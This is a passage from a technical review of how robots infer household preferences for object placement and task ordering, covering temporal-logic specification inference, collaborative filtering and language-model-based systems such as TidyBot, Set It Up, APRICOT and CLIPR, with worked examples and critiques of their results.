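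Shah and colleagues tested this version on 24 simulated air-combat exercises, in which an expert judged whether the friendly side had met each of three objectives. When trained on both successes and failures, the method did better than the best neural network on one objective and worse on the other two. When trained only on successes, the neural network classified every exercise as a success, while specification inference identified 63% of the failures on two objectives and all of them on the third.

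Even with labels, the method added unnecessary clauses. One objective was to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. The inferred rule included that limit but also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons. Shah and colleagues explain that the objective did not depend on weapons release, and that the clause appeared because release often accompanied success.

A learner that also has bad examples doesn't need the size principle. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, look for the shortest formula that separates good recordings from bad ones, because short formulas are easier to understand. With good recordings alone, that preference would produce a nearly empty rule. To allow for faulty sensors, their method assumes that the true sequence of events differs from the recorded one by at most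 a set number of true-or-false values, and requires only that at least one sequence within that distance fits the formula. This helps if a camera briefly lost sight of the fork, but it could also cause a genuine exception to be treated as a recording error.

Labels can make learning very efficient. In Roy and Huang (2026), *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, a program started with ten labelled sequences of events, then requested labels for sequences on which its remaining candidate rules disagreed. It identified all 36 target rules, even with up to 5.1 million candidates. On average, it needed 6.2 further labels when any sequence of events was allowed and 2.5 when the environment limited which sequences were possible. The labels came from a simulated teacher that always answered correctly, and the program was given the relevant propositions from the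 start.

### Seventy-one dinner tables

For the table-setting study, Shah and colleagues recorded 71 demonstrations by six participants. The participants had to avoid a centrepiece while laying up to eight pieces: a dinner plate, a small plate, a bowl, a mug, a water glass, a knife, a fork and a spoon. A motion-capture system tracked every piece and the participant's wrists. The study used four versions of the table for different meals, each with its own selection of pieces.

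The true specification had twelve clauses. One required the wrists to stay clear of the centrepiece, and eight required each piece to reach its place if the meal called for it. The other three required the dinner plate to be placed before the small plate and the bowl, and the small plate before the bowl. The remaining 25 pairs of pieces could go in either order. In some versions of the table the plates and bowl formed a stack, so their order was largely a physical necessity. The study therefore shows that the method can find a necessary order among many optional ones, but it doesn't test whether the method can recognise a social convention.

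Shah and colleagues ran the inference on subsets of different sizes. With the sets-of-chains prior, the true specification was among the five most probable candidates in every case. With the forest prior, the inferred specification contained extra orderings. They report more than 90% similarity between the inferred and true specifications, where similarity is the number of clauses they share divided by the number that appear in either. A specification with a high score can still include a false rule, since one with all twelve true clauses and one false clause scores 12/13, or 92%.

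The subsets also contained more demonstrations than a household would typically provide. The published plots for the dinner table start at 30 demonstrations, so they don't show what the method would infer from three or four.

Shah and colleagues also specified in advance where each piece belonged, how far it could be from that spot or how much it could turn, and which pieces each meal called for. Each piece had the same place in every version of the table, and marks on the table showed participants where it was. Because the program was given the propositions, it only had to choose the clauses. Shah and colleagues leave learning the propositions and the specification together to future work.

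If a robot had to infer where each object goes, its mistakes would carry over into the specification. Suppose it had inferred that the vase goes one cell to the right of the cup. If the cup is in cell 8 and the person puts the vase in cell 6, the robot records that the vase never reached its place and may then conclude that the vase is optional.

### Fork before spoon

With the forest prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable specification had one extra clause, which required the fork to be placed before the spoon. Shah and colleagues went back to the recordings and found that only four of the 71 demonstrations broke this rule.

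It is tempting to say that the size principle caused the mistake, because 67 doublings outweighed four exceptions. Whether that is right depends on the penalty for an exception, which the papers define as

ε = 4 × log 2 × (number of possible clauses).

With 37 possible clauses, ε is about 103. Shah and colleagues say they chose it so that one violation would cancel the contribution of four satisfying demonstrations. Its size suggests a penalty on the logarithm of the likelihood, equal to four demonstrations that each satisfy all 37 clauses. On that reading, each exception puts the fork rule 160 doublings further behind the true specification. The penalty accounts for 148 of these, and the other 12 are what the true specification gains from the same demonstration. Four exceptions add up to 640 doublings, against a gain of 67, so the fork rule should have lost by a wide margin.

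The likelihood formula as printed uses ε differently, as the weight of a demonstration that breaks the rule. A demonstration that satisfies the true specification has a weight of 2¹², or 4,096, so an exception with a weight of 103 reduces the likelihood by a factor of only about 40. Four exceptions reduce it by a factor of about 2²¹, and the fork rule wins easily. But the likelihood is the same under the sets-of-chains prior, so the fork rule should have won there too, yet the true specification stayed among the top five.

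Shah and colleagues attribute the extra orderings to the forest prior's bias towards longer chains, but the published settings don't obviously produce that bias. With those settings and eight pieces, the average number of ordered pairs is about 11 under the sets-of-chains prior and fewer than five under the forest prior. The forest prior also makes the true specification ten times as probable as the one with the extra fork clause, compared with 2.6 times under the sets-of-chains prior. The sampler may not have explored enough specifications in its 10,000 steps, or the program may have used settings that differ from the printed ones. Both explanations are inferences from the published formulas, and the papers don't directly support either.

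A more realistic penalty would not have removed the problem. Suppose that a person who holds the fork rule forgets it 5% of the time, while a person without a rule chooses at random. If both pieces were on the table every time, picking up the fork first in 67 of 71 demonstrations would favour the fork rule by more than a hundred trillion to one. The comparison leaves out the most likely explanation, which is that people tend to pick up the fork first but don't care about the order. A learner cannot represent such a habit if it assumes that people without a rule choose at random.

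The number 71 also overstates the evidence. The likelihood treats the demonstrations as independent, but they came from six people, who each presumably set the table much the same way every time. A demonstration also counts as satisfying the clause if the meal needed no fork or no spoon, so some of the 67 may contain no evidence about the order.

Shah and colleagues classify the clause requiring the fork before the spoon as "extra" rather than "incorrect", since a robot that always lays the fork first still sets the table acceptably. That is true while the robot works alone, but if it uses the same specification to check someone else's work, it will reject a table where the spoon was laid first. It will also hold back the spoon needlessly if a person is still drying the fork. A robot that plans with the whole posterior instead of the single best candidate can account for the possibility that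 the order doesn't matter.

### Fewer demonstrations and fewer givens

Röfer and colleagues infer habitual order from two to seven demonstrations per task. Their program first looks at timing. If one step comes before another in both of two demonstrations, it gives that order a probability of 0.875, and if this happens in all of seven, 0.996. It then reduces the probability unless something about the objects suggests a reason for the order. One such reason is that a person has to pick up an object before putting it down, or pick up tongs before using them to move a sausage. Another is that an object already on the table helps to predict where the next one goes, as a plate does for the cutlery around it. The program judges this by how little the distance and direction between the two objects vary across demonstrations.

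To imitate people with fixed habits, Röfer and colleagues selected demonstrations that mostly followed similar orders. They scored each method on how well the orderings it inferred as required matched the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. Their program scored 0.92, compared with 0.82 for an older method that keeps every observed order until a demonstration contradicts it. When the demonstrations were more varied, the older method scored higher than theirs once it had more than about three demonstrations.

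The older method would have dropped the fork rule at the first exception, but seven demonstrations drawn at random from Shah and colleagues' 71 would contain none of the four exceptions about 65% of the time. The older method is also more sensitive to tracking errors. When Röfer and colleagues swapped similar events with 30% probability, its score on the varied demonstrations fell by 0.20, while their own method's score fell by 0.07.

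Their use of object positions would probably not have helped with the fork. On a table with marked places, the fork and spoon are always the same distance apart, so the position of one predicts the position of the other. Positions can show that two objects are unrelated only if the objects' places vary independently, much as the robot could distinguish the centre rule from the cup rule only when the cup moved.

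Inferring a program instead of a formula still doesn't establish whether the person cared about the order of the steps, as with the fork and spoon. In a tidying task that Zandonati and colleagues describe, one candidate program put the utensils in a cup before putting the other items in a bowl. It received a score of zero because the person had filled the bowl first in the demonstration, although that order may not have mattered to them.

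*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) relaxes both the template and the propositions. It builds formulas by recombining parts of earlier ones and learns the thresholds inside each proposition, such as how close counts as "at the green region". It looks for rules that the expert always follows and that a robot pursuing only the task's reward would break. This takes 20 demonstrations for a navigation task and 100 for wiping a surface or inserting a peg. Researchers still have to supply the relevant measurements.

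One navigation task required visits to red, green and blue regions in that order. In a published example, learning what counts as "in place" was easier than learning the order. The program estimated all three distance thresholds to within 0.001 of the true values but got the structure of the formula slightly wrong, and 18.5% of the movements that fully obeyed the learned rule broke the real one.

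Much current work does not infer ordering rules from demonstrations. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) assumes a fixed vocabulary of propositions and takes the temporal rule as an instruction at runtime. *RoboLongR* (2026) lists any order of tableware as valid in its "Set The Table" evaluation task. Its prerequisites come from the physical structure of each task, so they don't include a household's preference for placing plates before cutlery.

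## Learning placement from other people and other tables

A robot that gives every rule the same prior probability ignores how other people set their tables. In the vase example, the robot started with equal priors, and the first demonstration left the centre rule and the cup rule tied. Suppose the robot had already watched 100 households, of which 80 followed the centre rule, 15 the cup rule and 5 no rule. With those shares as the prior, the same demonstration gives the centre rule a probability of 0.84 and the cup rule 0.16. The robot can then make a reasonable guess about where the vase goes when the cup moves, without a second demonstration from the new household.

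Real preferences don't come as a list of three rules with a count for each, so researchers have had to find other ways to apply what earlier people did to new cases.

### Borrowing from people with similar tastes

Online shops recommend products by collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from those of people who chose alike in the past. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, applied it to putting away groceries. For each pair of items, their program predicts whether a person wants both on the same shelf, from 0 (apart) to 1 (together). Suppose two people have answered four such questions and a third has answered three:

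| Same shelf? | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt and pepper | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tea and sugar | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flour and sugar | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coffee and honey | 1 | 0 | ? |

The average answer for coffee and honey is 0.5, which is no help. But Carla has agreed with Anna every time and disagreed with Ben twice, so 1 is the better guess. To do the same with a thousand people, the program fits the formula

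prediction = μ + b(pair) + b(person) + s(pair) · t(person).

Here μ is the average of all known answers, b(pair) is how far a pair scores above or below that average, and b(person) is how much a person tends to group things in general. The last term captures the person's taste, and the program computes it by multiplying two short lists of numbers, s and t, entry by entry and adding up the results.

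In the example, one number per person (t) and one per pair (s) are enough. Let μ + b(pair) be 1 for salt and pepper and 0.5 for the other pairs, and let b(person) be 0. Let t be 1 for Anna and Carla and −1 for Ben; let s be 0 for salt and pepper, 0.5 for tea and sugar and for coffee and honey, and −0.5 for flour and sugar. These values reproduce all eleven known answers and predict 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 for the missing one. Nobody tells the program what t stands for, but here it separates people who keep sweeteners with drinks from people who keep sugar with the baking things.

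Abdo and colleagues used three numbers per person. They collected 37,597 answers of "no", "maybe" or "yes" from 1,284 people. After 12 answers from a new person, the program predicted the person's other answers exactly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for the average answer. In another test, 15 people arranged 17 groceries on up to six shelves. When the researchers removed one item, the program put it on the wrong shelf 19% of the time, compared with 36% for a program that used average answers. With ten items missing, the error rates were 41% and 54%. Human volunteers completing strangers' shelves misplaced a third of the ten missing items.

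Setting a table is harder than choosing a shelf because a few centimetres matter. In *My House, My Rules*, Kapelyukh and Johns (2021) predicted exact positions with two neural networks. The first compresses a person's arrangement into a short list of numbers, called a style vector, and the second uses that vector to predict where each object goes. Kapelyukh and Johns trained the networks together to reproduce arrangements that 67 people had made in a simulator. The vector is so short that it can only capture traits that affect many objects at once. With only two numbers per vector, the vectors for the dining table formed separate clusters for left-handed and right-handed people.

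They then hid one object from the arrangement of each of eight new people and predicted its place. The average errors, in centimetres, were:

| | Cup | Fork | Knife | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average position in the training data | 11.4 | 15.1 | 13.5 | 1.6 |
| Style vector | 5.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The average position works for the plate, which nearly everyone puts in the same place. It fails for the fork, probably because some people put it on the left and others on the right, so the average falls in between, which suits neither group. The style vector avoids this problem because the positions of the knife and the other objects show which side the person prefers.

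Other people's data can also correct careless placement. The eight people rated the program's version of their own dining table 9.1 out of 10 on average, and an exact copy of their own arrangement 8.6. Kapelyukh and Johns attribute the difference to small errors in each person's arrangement, which the training data smooths out. Eight raters are too few to be sure of a difference that small.

### Borrowing from other tables

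Someone who has shown a robot where the fork goes beside a dinner plate shouldn't have to show it again for a child's plate. *Learning Few-Shot Object Placement with Intra-Category Transfer* (Röfer, Buchanan and colleagues, 2024) treats every plate as a larger or smaller version of one reference plate. Each class of object has its own reference, whose coordinate system is called the canonical frame.

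To find the scale, the program matches points on the new plate to points on the reference and averages the ratios of the distances between them. If the reference plate is 27 cm across and the child's plate is 18 cm, the ratio is 1.5. A fork that belongs 16.5 cm from the centre of the reference plate then goes 11 cm from the centre of the child's plate, 2 cm from the rim. Without scaling, the gap would be 7.5 cm. In simulated scenes that included dinner tables, desks and living rooms, scaling cut the average position error from about 14% of the size of the scene to about 5.5%.

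For each object already on the table, the program next fits a normal distribution to the fork's positions and angles relative to that object across the demonstrations. To place a fork on a new table, it multiplies these distributions and searches for the pose with the highest product. It draws 100,000 candidate poses, averages the best ten, draws more around that average, and repeats until the result stops improving.

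An object has more influence if its distance from the fork varies little between demonstrations. Suppose the distribution based on the plate peaks at 20 cm from the edge of the table, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the one based on a candle peaks at 30 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Their product peaks at 20.4 cm, so the candle has little effect. However, the influence of several irrelevant objects can add up. With only a few demonstrations, the distance to one of them may also vary little by chance.

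Röfer and colleagues therefore remove objects that add no information. In their example, a cup sits on a coffee table in front of a sofa. The program copies the cup's position relative to the sofa into another room, where the coffee table stands somewhere else. The copied position fits the sofa but is very unlikely given the coffee table. The program keeps the coffee table because it adds information that the sofa doesn't. It tends to leave out an object if copied positions are rarely unlikely relative to that object.

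Without distractors, the average error was 5.4% of the scene's size after five demonstrations and 6.7% after three. When the researchers added five distractors to each scene, the error rose to 36%, or to 13% if the program pruned irrelevant objects. The distractors were easy to detect because they stood in random places, so pruning would not help with an irrelevant cup that always stands in the same spot beside the plate.

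For a test on a real robot, the researchers trained the program with four demonstrations for each type of table, using ordinary tableware. The robot then set tables with pieces it had not seen before, including a small children's plate, in an order the researchers supplied. The researchers asked 111 people to score 30 pictures of the robot's tables and 10 of tables set by humans. The robot's average score was 73.3% of the human average for tables without a tray and 62.2% for tables with one. The raters were strangers judging how good the tables looked, so their scores don't show whether the robot had learned what its teacher wanted.

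### Criteria that people can read

A style vector can put the fork in the right place without giving anyone a reason for it. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, replace it with four stated criteria:

- Spatial practicality: things go where they fit the room best.
- Habitual convenience: things in frequent use are easy to reach.
- Semantic coherence: things that people use for the same task go together.
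- Commonsense appropriateness: things are where most people would expect them.

In an online study, 63 participants arranged objects in a kitchen and a living room, once from scratch and once by changing an existing layout. After each task they rated their satisfaction and how much they agreed with twelve statements, three for each of the four criteria, such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine". Factor analysis, which groups statements whose ratings rise and fall together, produced four groups that largely matched the criteria and accounted for 61% of the variation.

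Three of the criteria also predicted satisfaction. An increase of one standard deviation in the spatial or semantic rating was associated with about three times the odds of higher satisfaction, and the same increase in the habitual rating was associated with 1.9 times the odds. The odds ratio for commonsense was 1.6, which was not statistically significant. Fashae and colleagues suggest that people mainly use common sense to rule out bad places, then use the other criteria to choose among the rest. These findings rely on what people said about their own choices, which may differ from what actually guided them.

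The researchers wrote a formula that scores a layout from 0 to 1 on each of the four criteria. They weighted the scores by the person's questionnaire answers and searched for the layout with the highest total. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of placements and focuses mostly on the promising ones.

They tested the planner on four participants who weighted the criteria differently. In the kitchen, it put eight of the ten objects where one participant had chosen to put them, and nine for another. In the living room, it matched four and six. The study's figures for the similarity between participants imply that two people typically agreed on about five of the ten objects in the kitchen and three or four in the living room. The planner therefore did clearly better than a copy of someone else's layout in three of the four cases. The exception was a participant who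 had weighted all four criteria equally.

*TidyFlow* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also relies on written criteria, but they describe tidiness in general. Its program learned to generate layouts for desks and tables that hold books, stationery, fruit or computer equipment. To create the training layouts, a vision-language model planned which objects belonged together, and a search found positions where everything fitted.

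The program uses a technique called flow matching. In training, it mixes a random layout with a tidy one, so that each object's position at time t is roughly

(1 − t) × random position + t × tidy position.

As t goes from 0 to 1, the object moves in a straight line from the random position to the tidy one. A neural network learns to predict the object's velocity from the mixed layout. To generate a new layout, the program starts with random positions and follows the predicted velocities. Different starting positions lead to different layouts, so the program can put a lamp on the left in one and on the right in another. A network that predicted a single position might put the lamp in the middle.

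Most of the raw layouts are unusable because objects overlap or stick out over the edge. A second network moves the objects apart in three rounds, which raises the share of valid layouts from 23.2% to 88.9% on general tables and from 10.6% to 57.9% on computer desks. Even after this, only 16% of layouts are valid on crowded desks with 18 objects.

Qian and colleagues rank the valid layouts by a tidiness score, a weighted average of six parts:

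| Part | Weight | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | 0.30 | Related objects close together |
| Alignment | 0.20 | Related objects in a row or column |
| Centring | 0.20 | Objects balanced around the middle of the table |
| Orientation | 0.15 | Objects turned as in the reference layout |
| Clearance | 0.15 | Space around each object |
| Group organisation | 0.10 | Related objects nearer than unrelated ones |

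The weights add up to 1.10, so the program divides the total by that amount. *TidyFlow* averaged 0.72 on general tables and 0.69 on computer desks, the highest averages among the five methods compared. It had an advantage because Qian and colleagues had used the same score to select its training layouts.

They also compared the score with the opinions of 47 people. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.55 and put 73% of pairs of layouts in the same order. Agreement was 88% for alignment but 50% for centring, which is no better than chance. Centring makes up almost a fifth of the score.

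### People unlike the rest

Data from other people helps most when the new person resembles some of them. Suppose Dora puts tea with sugar but keeps coffee away from honey. In the grocery example, the program has learned to treat those two pairs alike, so no value of t fits both of her answers. The best compromise is t = 0. At that value, the program predicts the average answer for every other pair, even though Dora stated clear preferences.

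Abdo and colleagues' formula for new people also penalises large values of b(person) and t, so predictions start near the average and move away from it as answers come in. This is sensible when the program has very little information. With only five of the 17 groceries on the shelves, average answers led to fewer mistakes than collaborative filtering. But the method relies on earlier users being representative of the new one and does not test whether they are. Retraining with Dora's answers could help if enough people share her habits.

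Kapelyukh and Johns add a similar pull by penalising style vectors that are far from zero, which represents the neutral style. The neutral style is a risky default, since the eight test users rated dining tables based on it 2.6 out of 10, compared with 9.1 for the personalised version. The pull that corrects a carelessly placed fork can also move one that the person put in an unusual place on purpose, because the program can't tell the two cases apart from a single arrangement.

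Fashae and colleagues give each person their own weights, but they use data from the whole group to estimate most of the criteria those weights apply to, such as how often people use an item and how easy each cupboard is to reach. One participant kept potatoes in the fridge, while the planner put them on a metal rack. If the rack scores higher than the fridge on all four criteria, no choice of weights will put the potatoes in the fridge. *TidyFlow* takes no information about the individual, so a left-handed person gets the same range of layouts as anyone else.

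The few-shot method of Röfer and colleagues avoids the problem because each model learns from a single set of demonstrations, with no data from other households. It can still average conflicting demonstrations within that set. If a person puts the napkin on the left at lunch and on the right at dinner, a normal distribution fitted to both positions peaks between them. The researchers leave distributions with several peaks to future work.

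Another way to avoid the pull is to train a separate model for each person. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) does this with five arrangements of the same room. Collin and Ayub tested the method on a benchmark built from the choices of 72 people (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025, *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*). The personal model placed 59% of objects correctly, the same as a method based on a large language model.

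The program did much worse in whole rooms with ten deliberately unusual styles, such as keeping everything within low reach. It found the right surface for only 17% of the objects that belonged somewhere, though it correctly left alone 56% of those that didn't. Letting a language model decide whenever the probabilities of the program's two best options differed by less than 0.05 raised the share placed correctly to 25% but lowered the share correctly left alone to 47%. A language model also invented the styles and layouts, so the results may not hold for real people with unusual habits.

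Most of these methods calculate something that could indicate uncertainty, but few of them use it:

| Method | What the program calculates | What the robot acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Abdo and colleagues | A rating for each pair | The rating, with no margin of error |
| Kapelyukh and Johns | The mean and variance of the style vector | The mean |
| Röfer and colleagues | A probability density over poses | The best pose found |
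| Fashae and colleagues | A score for each layout | The best layout found |
| Qian and colleagues | 32 candidate layouts | The valid layout with the highest score |
| Collin and Ayub | A probability for each surface | The best surface, or a language model's choice if the top two are close |

A rating of 0.5 could mean either that the person doesn't mind where the coffee goes, or that people disagree and the program can't tell which shelf this person prefers. The robot can use either shelf in the first case but should ask in the second.

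The robot doesn't use the other quantities, and they could mislead it if it did. The variety among *TidyFlow*'s 32 layouts reflects the variety in its training data, so it would be the same for a person whose preferences were already known. In the few-shot method, a pose has six dimensions, three for position and three for rotation, but five demonstrations can vary in at most four independent directions. Unless the program adds some spread in the remaining directions, the estimated spread there is zero, and the robot would look certain about things it has barely observed.

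A full posterior over rules would let a person's own demonstrations outweigh the data from other households, but an unusual person would have to give more of them. Suppose 95% of earlier households followed the centre rule, 4.9% had no rule and 0.1% followed the cup rule. A new person who follows the cup rule puts the vase in cell 6 when the cup is in cell 5, then in cell 9 when the cup is in cell 8. With equal priors, these two demonstrations would give the cup rule a probability of 0.98. With the household data as the prior, the cup rule gets only 0.08 and the centre rule gets 0.88. A third demonstration, with the cup somewhere else and the vase again to its right, raises the cup rule to 0.86. If the robot had given the cup rule a prior of zero because no earlier household followed it, no number of demonstrations would be enough.

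## Using language models to state the rule

A robot can predict one household's preferences from other households' choices only if someone has recorded those choices, and for most tasks nobody has. Large language models are another source of prior knowledge, because their training text contains many descriptions of how people arrange kitchens, wardrobes and tables. A program describes a few examples in text, the language model proposes a general rule that covers them, and a planner applies the rule to new objects.

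### From examples to a sentence

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind for a robot that picks things up off the floor. In one example, a person puts a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. The program writes each placement as a line of code naming the object and its destination. The language model then completes a comment summarising the code: light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes in the closet. A second prompt contains this summary and a list of new objects, and the model fills in where each one goes.

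The summary also makes image classification easier, because the classifier only has to distinguish light clothes from dark ones rather than name every garment. On photographs from the real robot, it was right 95.5% of the time when it used the summary's categories and 70.7% when it used a list of the objects in the room.

Wu and colleagues tested the language step on 96 written scenarios. Each had two to five places to put things, with two example placements for each, so the model saw four to ten examples. It then had to place the same number of new objects.

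| How the program placed new objects | Correct |
|---|---|
| Common sense, with no examples | 45.6% |
| Examples, with no stated rule | 78.5% |
| Same place as the example with the most similar name | 83.7% |
| Rule written by the language model | 91.2% |
| Rule written by a person | 97.5% |

Random guessing would get about 30% right, so common sense alone is a weak guide to what a particular person wants. Adding examples improved the results a lot, although *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn mostly the format and the list of possible answers from the examples in a prompt, and much less from how inputs are paired with answers. Here the prompt without examples already listed the possible places, so the improvement must have come from the pairings.

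The last two rows suggest that most of the remaining errors came from the rules themselves rather than from applying them. Some summaries just listed the objects in the examples, which doesn't help with a new object. Others merged the top drawer and the bottom drawer into "drawers". When Wu and colleagues applied the rules to the examples themselves, 8% of the placements were wrong, so simply checking the rules against the examples would have caught some bad ones.

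A rule can pass that check and still be wrong. "Dark shirts go in the closet and everything else goes in the drawer" fits the four clothing examples as well as the published summary does. The two rules disagree about black socks, but the examples include no dark socks. The rule about colour may sound more natural, but the person's choices don't support it over the other.

A summary of the first vase demonstration would have the same problem, because the centre rule and the cup rule explain it equally well. A language model that writes "put the vase in the middle of the table" discards the cup rule. That rule may even be lost before the model writes a summary, because TidyBot's format records only an object and its destination. The entry would read "vase, middle of the table", and nothing in the text would lead the model to propose a rule about the cup.

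Wu and colleagues tested the real robot in eight scenarios, running each three times with ten objects to put away. The robot put 85.0% of the 240 objects in the right place. The language model chose the right destination for every object the overhead camera found, so the failures came from finding, recognising and handling objects. In a separate survey, 40 people compared TidyBot's placements with those of the similar-name method. They preferred TidyBot's in 46.9% of cases and the other method's in 19.1%, and had no preference in the rest. The survey asked them to judge how well the placements fitted someone else's examples, so it didn't measure whether they would want their own things there.

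### From a sentence to positions

To set a table, a robot must choose a position and an angle for each object, whereas to tidy a floor it only has to choose a drawer. *Set It Up* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) turns a vague instruction, such as "set up a breakfast table for me", into exact positions. An extended version followed in August 2025. The method needs five example layouts and a general description, in structured plain English, of how to set a table. The description covers common patterns, such as a Western or a Chinese place setting, and the steps for working out an arrangement. A person has to write it once for all dining tables.

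1. A language model turns the description into the outline of a Python program, with one function for each step.
2. A second model writes the code for each function. If a step needs judgement, such as working out the number of diners from the instruction, the code calls a language model when it runs.
3. A third model checks each function against the five examples. If they disagree, it rewrites the description of that function and the second model tries again. On average this takes 1.2 attempts per function.
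4. For a new instruction and set of objects, the finished program produces a list of spatial relations, chosen from a library of 48.
5. A set of generative models turns the relations into positions.

The library includes relations that the Gaussian bumps could not express, such as one object being to the right of another, or two candles standing symmetrically about a vase.

The generative models are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from examples. Xu and colleagues trained a separate one for each relation, using layouts that a computer had generated from simple geometric rules. Suppose a plate belongs in the central column of the table, near the front edge, to the right of the fork and to the left of the knife. The program starts the plate in a random position and repeatedly applies

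new position = old position − C × (sum of the noise predicted by the four models) + D × random noise,

where C sets the size of the step and D the amount of fresh noise. It makes 20 such updates at each noise level, from the highest to the lowest, and the plate drifts towards a position that satisfies all four relations. Because the program only has to add up the predictions, it can handle a new combination of relations without retraining.

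Xu and colleagues tested the method on 15 dining tables. They measured the share of objects that fitted on the table without colliding, and the share of practical requirements that each layout met, such as keeping cutlery within the diner's reach. Fifteen graduate students also rated pictures of the tables.

| Method | Objects that fit | Requirements met | Rated function (1–3) | Rated looks (1–2) |
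|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model gives positions, from examples only | 63.1% | 40.7% | 1.83 | 1.89 |
| The same, with the written description | 82.1% | 67.7% | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Program written in one go, then diffusion models | 53.3% | 70.8% | 2.62 | 1.30 |
| *Set It Up* | 94.0% | 89.1% | 2.86 | 1.87 |

A language model that works directly from examples can produce a table that looks as good as the full method's but is much less practical to eat at. The third row shows that relations and diffusion models are not enough by themselves. When the language model wrote the program in one go, the relations often conflicted, leaving no good layout for the diffusion models to find. The full method's failures were mostly slight collisions on crowded tables. In a demonstration with two robot arms, the full method laid a buffet for six with more than 30 objects, using the program it had already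 written for ordinary dining tables.

The ratings measure whether a table suited the instruction, not whether it matched the habits of the person who supplied the examples. Most of the program's information about table setting comes from the written description, and the five examples are used only to correct it. One correction shows how an accident can become a rule. The description said to put the seasoning on the side of the table, but in all the examples it was on the right, so the checking model changed the text to "on the right side". Xu and colleagues present this as filling in a missing detail, and they may be right. But someone who picked a side at random each time would still put the seasoning on the same side in all five examples one time in sixteen. The finished program doesn't indicate that this line rests on weaker evidence than the others.

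### Keeping several rules open

A language model can propose several rules as easily as one. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) uses this to teach a robot where groceries go in a fridge. The robot watches a person put away four items in each of two demonstrations, and a vision-language model describes the demonstrations in text. A language model then proposes five preferences that all fit both demonstrations, and the program gives each a probability of one fifth.

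Next, the program makes a plan for each preference and scores every plan against all five. If one plan scores well enough on average to meet a computed stopping rule, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the yes-or-no question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. To predict the answers, the program uses a language model to simulate a user with each preference in turn. If users with two of the preferences would clearly say yes and those with the other three would clearly say no, a "yes" leaves those two preferences with a probability of about one half each.

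In 100 simulated cases, *APRICOT* found the right preference 58% of the time and asked 2.15 questions on average. A language model that summarised the demonstrations without asking any questions was right 35% of the time. One that ran the whole conversation was right only 39% of the time and asked more than three times as many questions as *APRICOT*. Tracking the probabilities therefore made the questions more useful.

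Wang and colleagues also traced the cause of each of the 42 failures. In 23 of them, a language model made a mistake that a better one might avoid, such as misreading a question, miscalculating a score or overlooking an object in a demonstration. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the overall accuracy is weak evidence of what the method could achieve today. The other 19 failures are harder to fix. In eight, the model and the user classified foods differently; for example, one counted tomatoes as fruit and the other as vegetables. In 11, none of the five proposed preferences matched the true one. The program's guarantee assumes that one of them does. When none does, further questions only help the robot choose among wrong answers.

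Even when the right candidate was present, asking too many questions lowered accuracy for the more complex preferences, such as those with exceptions or conditions. This happened because each wrong answer from the simulated user shifted the probabilities in the wrong direction.

The method also ran on nine scenarios with a real fridge. In five of them, the program asked no questions, and in two of those five it inferred the wrong preference. Whether it asked depended only on whether the candidate rules agreed, and five rules from the same language model can agree because they share a mistake.

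### Asking the person to state the rule

Another option is to ask users about their preferences instead of collecting demonstrations. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that uses a language model to interview the user. It starts with about ten typical requests, each with several possible responses but no indication of which the user would prefer. It identifies how the responses differ, such as in the temperature or sweetness of a drink, and generates questions about the differences that the conversation hasn't settled. It then writes a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold", and uses the list whenever it has to choose.

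The list is short, the user can read it, and a different language model can often use it with little loss of accuracy. Hyk and Saisubramanian tested the system on three sets of household requests, using a simulated user whose preferences they had invented. The figures are averages over four language models.

| Method | Kitchen requests | Tidying objects away | Fetching drinks and snacks |
|---|---|---|---|
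| No information about the user | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |
| TidyBot's method | 75.3% | 35.5% | 31.0% |
| Interview, keeping the transcript | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| CLIPR | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |

The fetching task depends on rankings, such as Coke before Pepsi before Sprite. Eleven examples reveal little about a ranking, and TidyBot's method did no better with them than a model with no information about the user. The test used much newer language models than the original TidyBot, so better models evidently can't make up for examples that leave the preference out.

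CLIPR's language model also determines when it has enough information, and ends the interview by adding a stop signal to its reply. Hyk and Saisubramanian don't test this decision separately. They don't report how often the model stopped before its limit of ten questions, or compare its choice with always asking a fixed number. The accuracy figures are only indirect evidence. CLIPR's 47.8% at tidying may mean that the model stopped too early, but it may also have reached the question limit or misapplied good rules. The model looks for differences within the typical requests, so its stopping decision is also only as good as those requests. If every drink on the list is cold, nothing there would prompt a question about temperature.

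A second mechanism is meant to catch what the interview misses. The user accepts or corrects each decision, and the program tracks its accuracy in each batch. After an initial check, it considers asking another question only when accuracy falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below its average. If earlier batches averaged 90% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the threshold is 84%. A program that is consistently right about half the time would seldom consider another question, because its accuracy stays close to its average.

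The program accepts a revised rule only if the rule would not have made recent decisions worse. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, this safeguard rejected 25 of 33 proposed revisions. But it can't reject a bad rule about situations that haven't come up yet.

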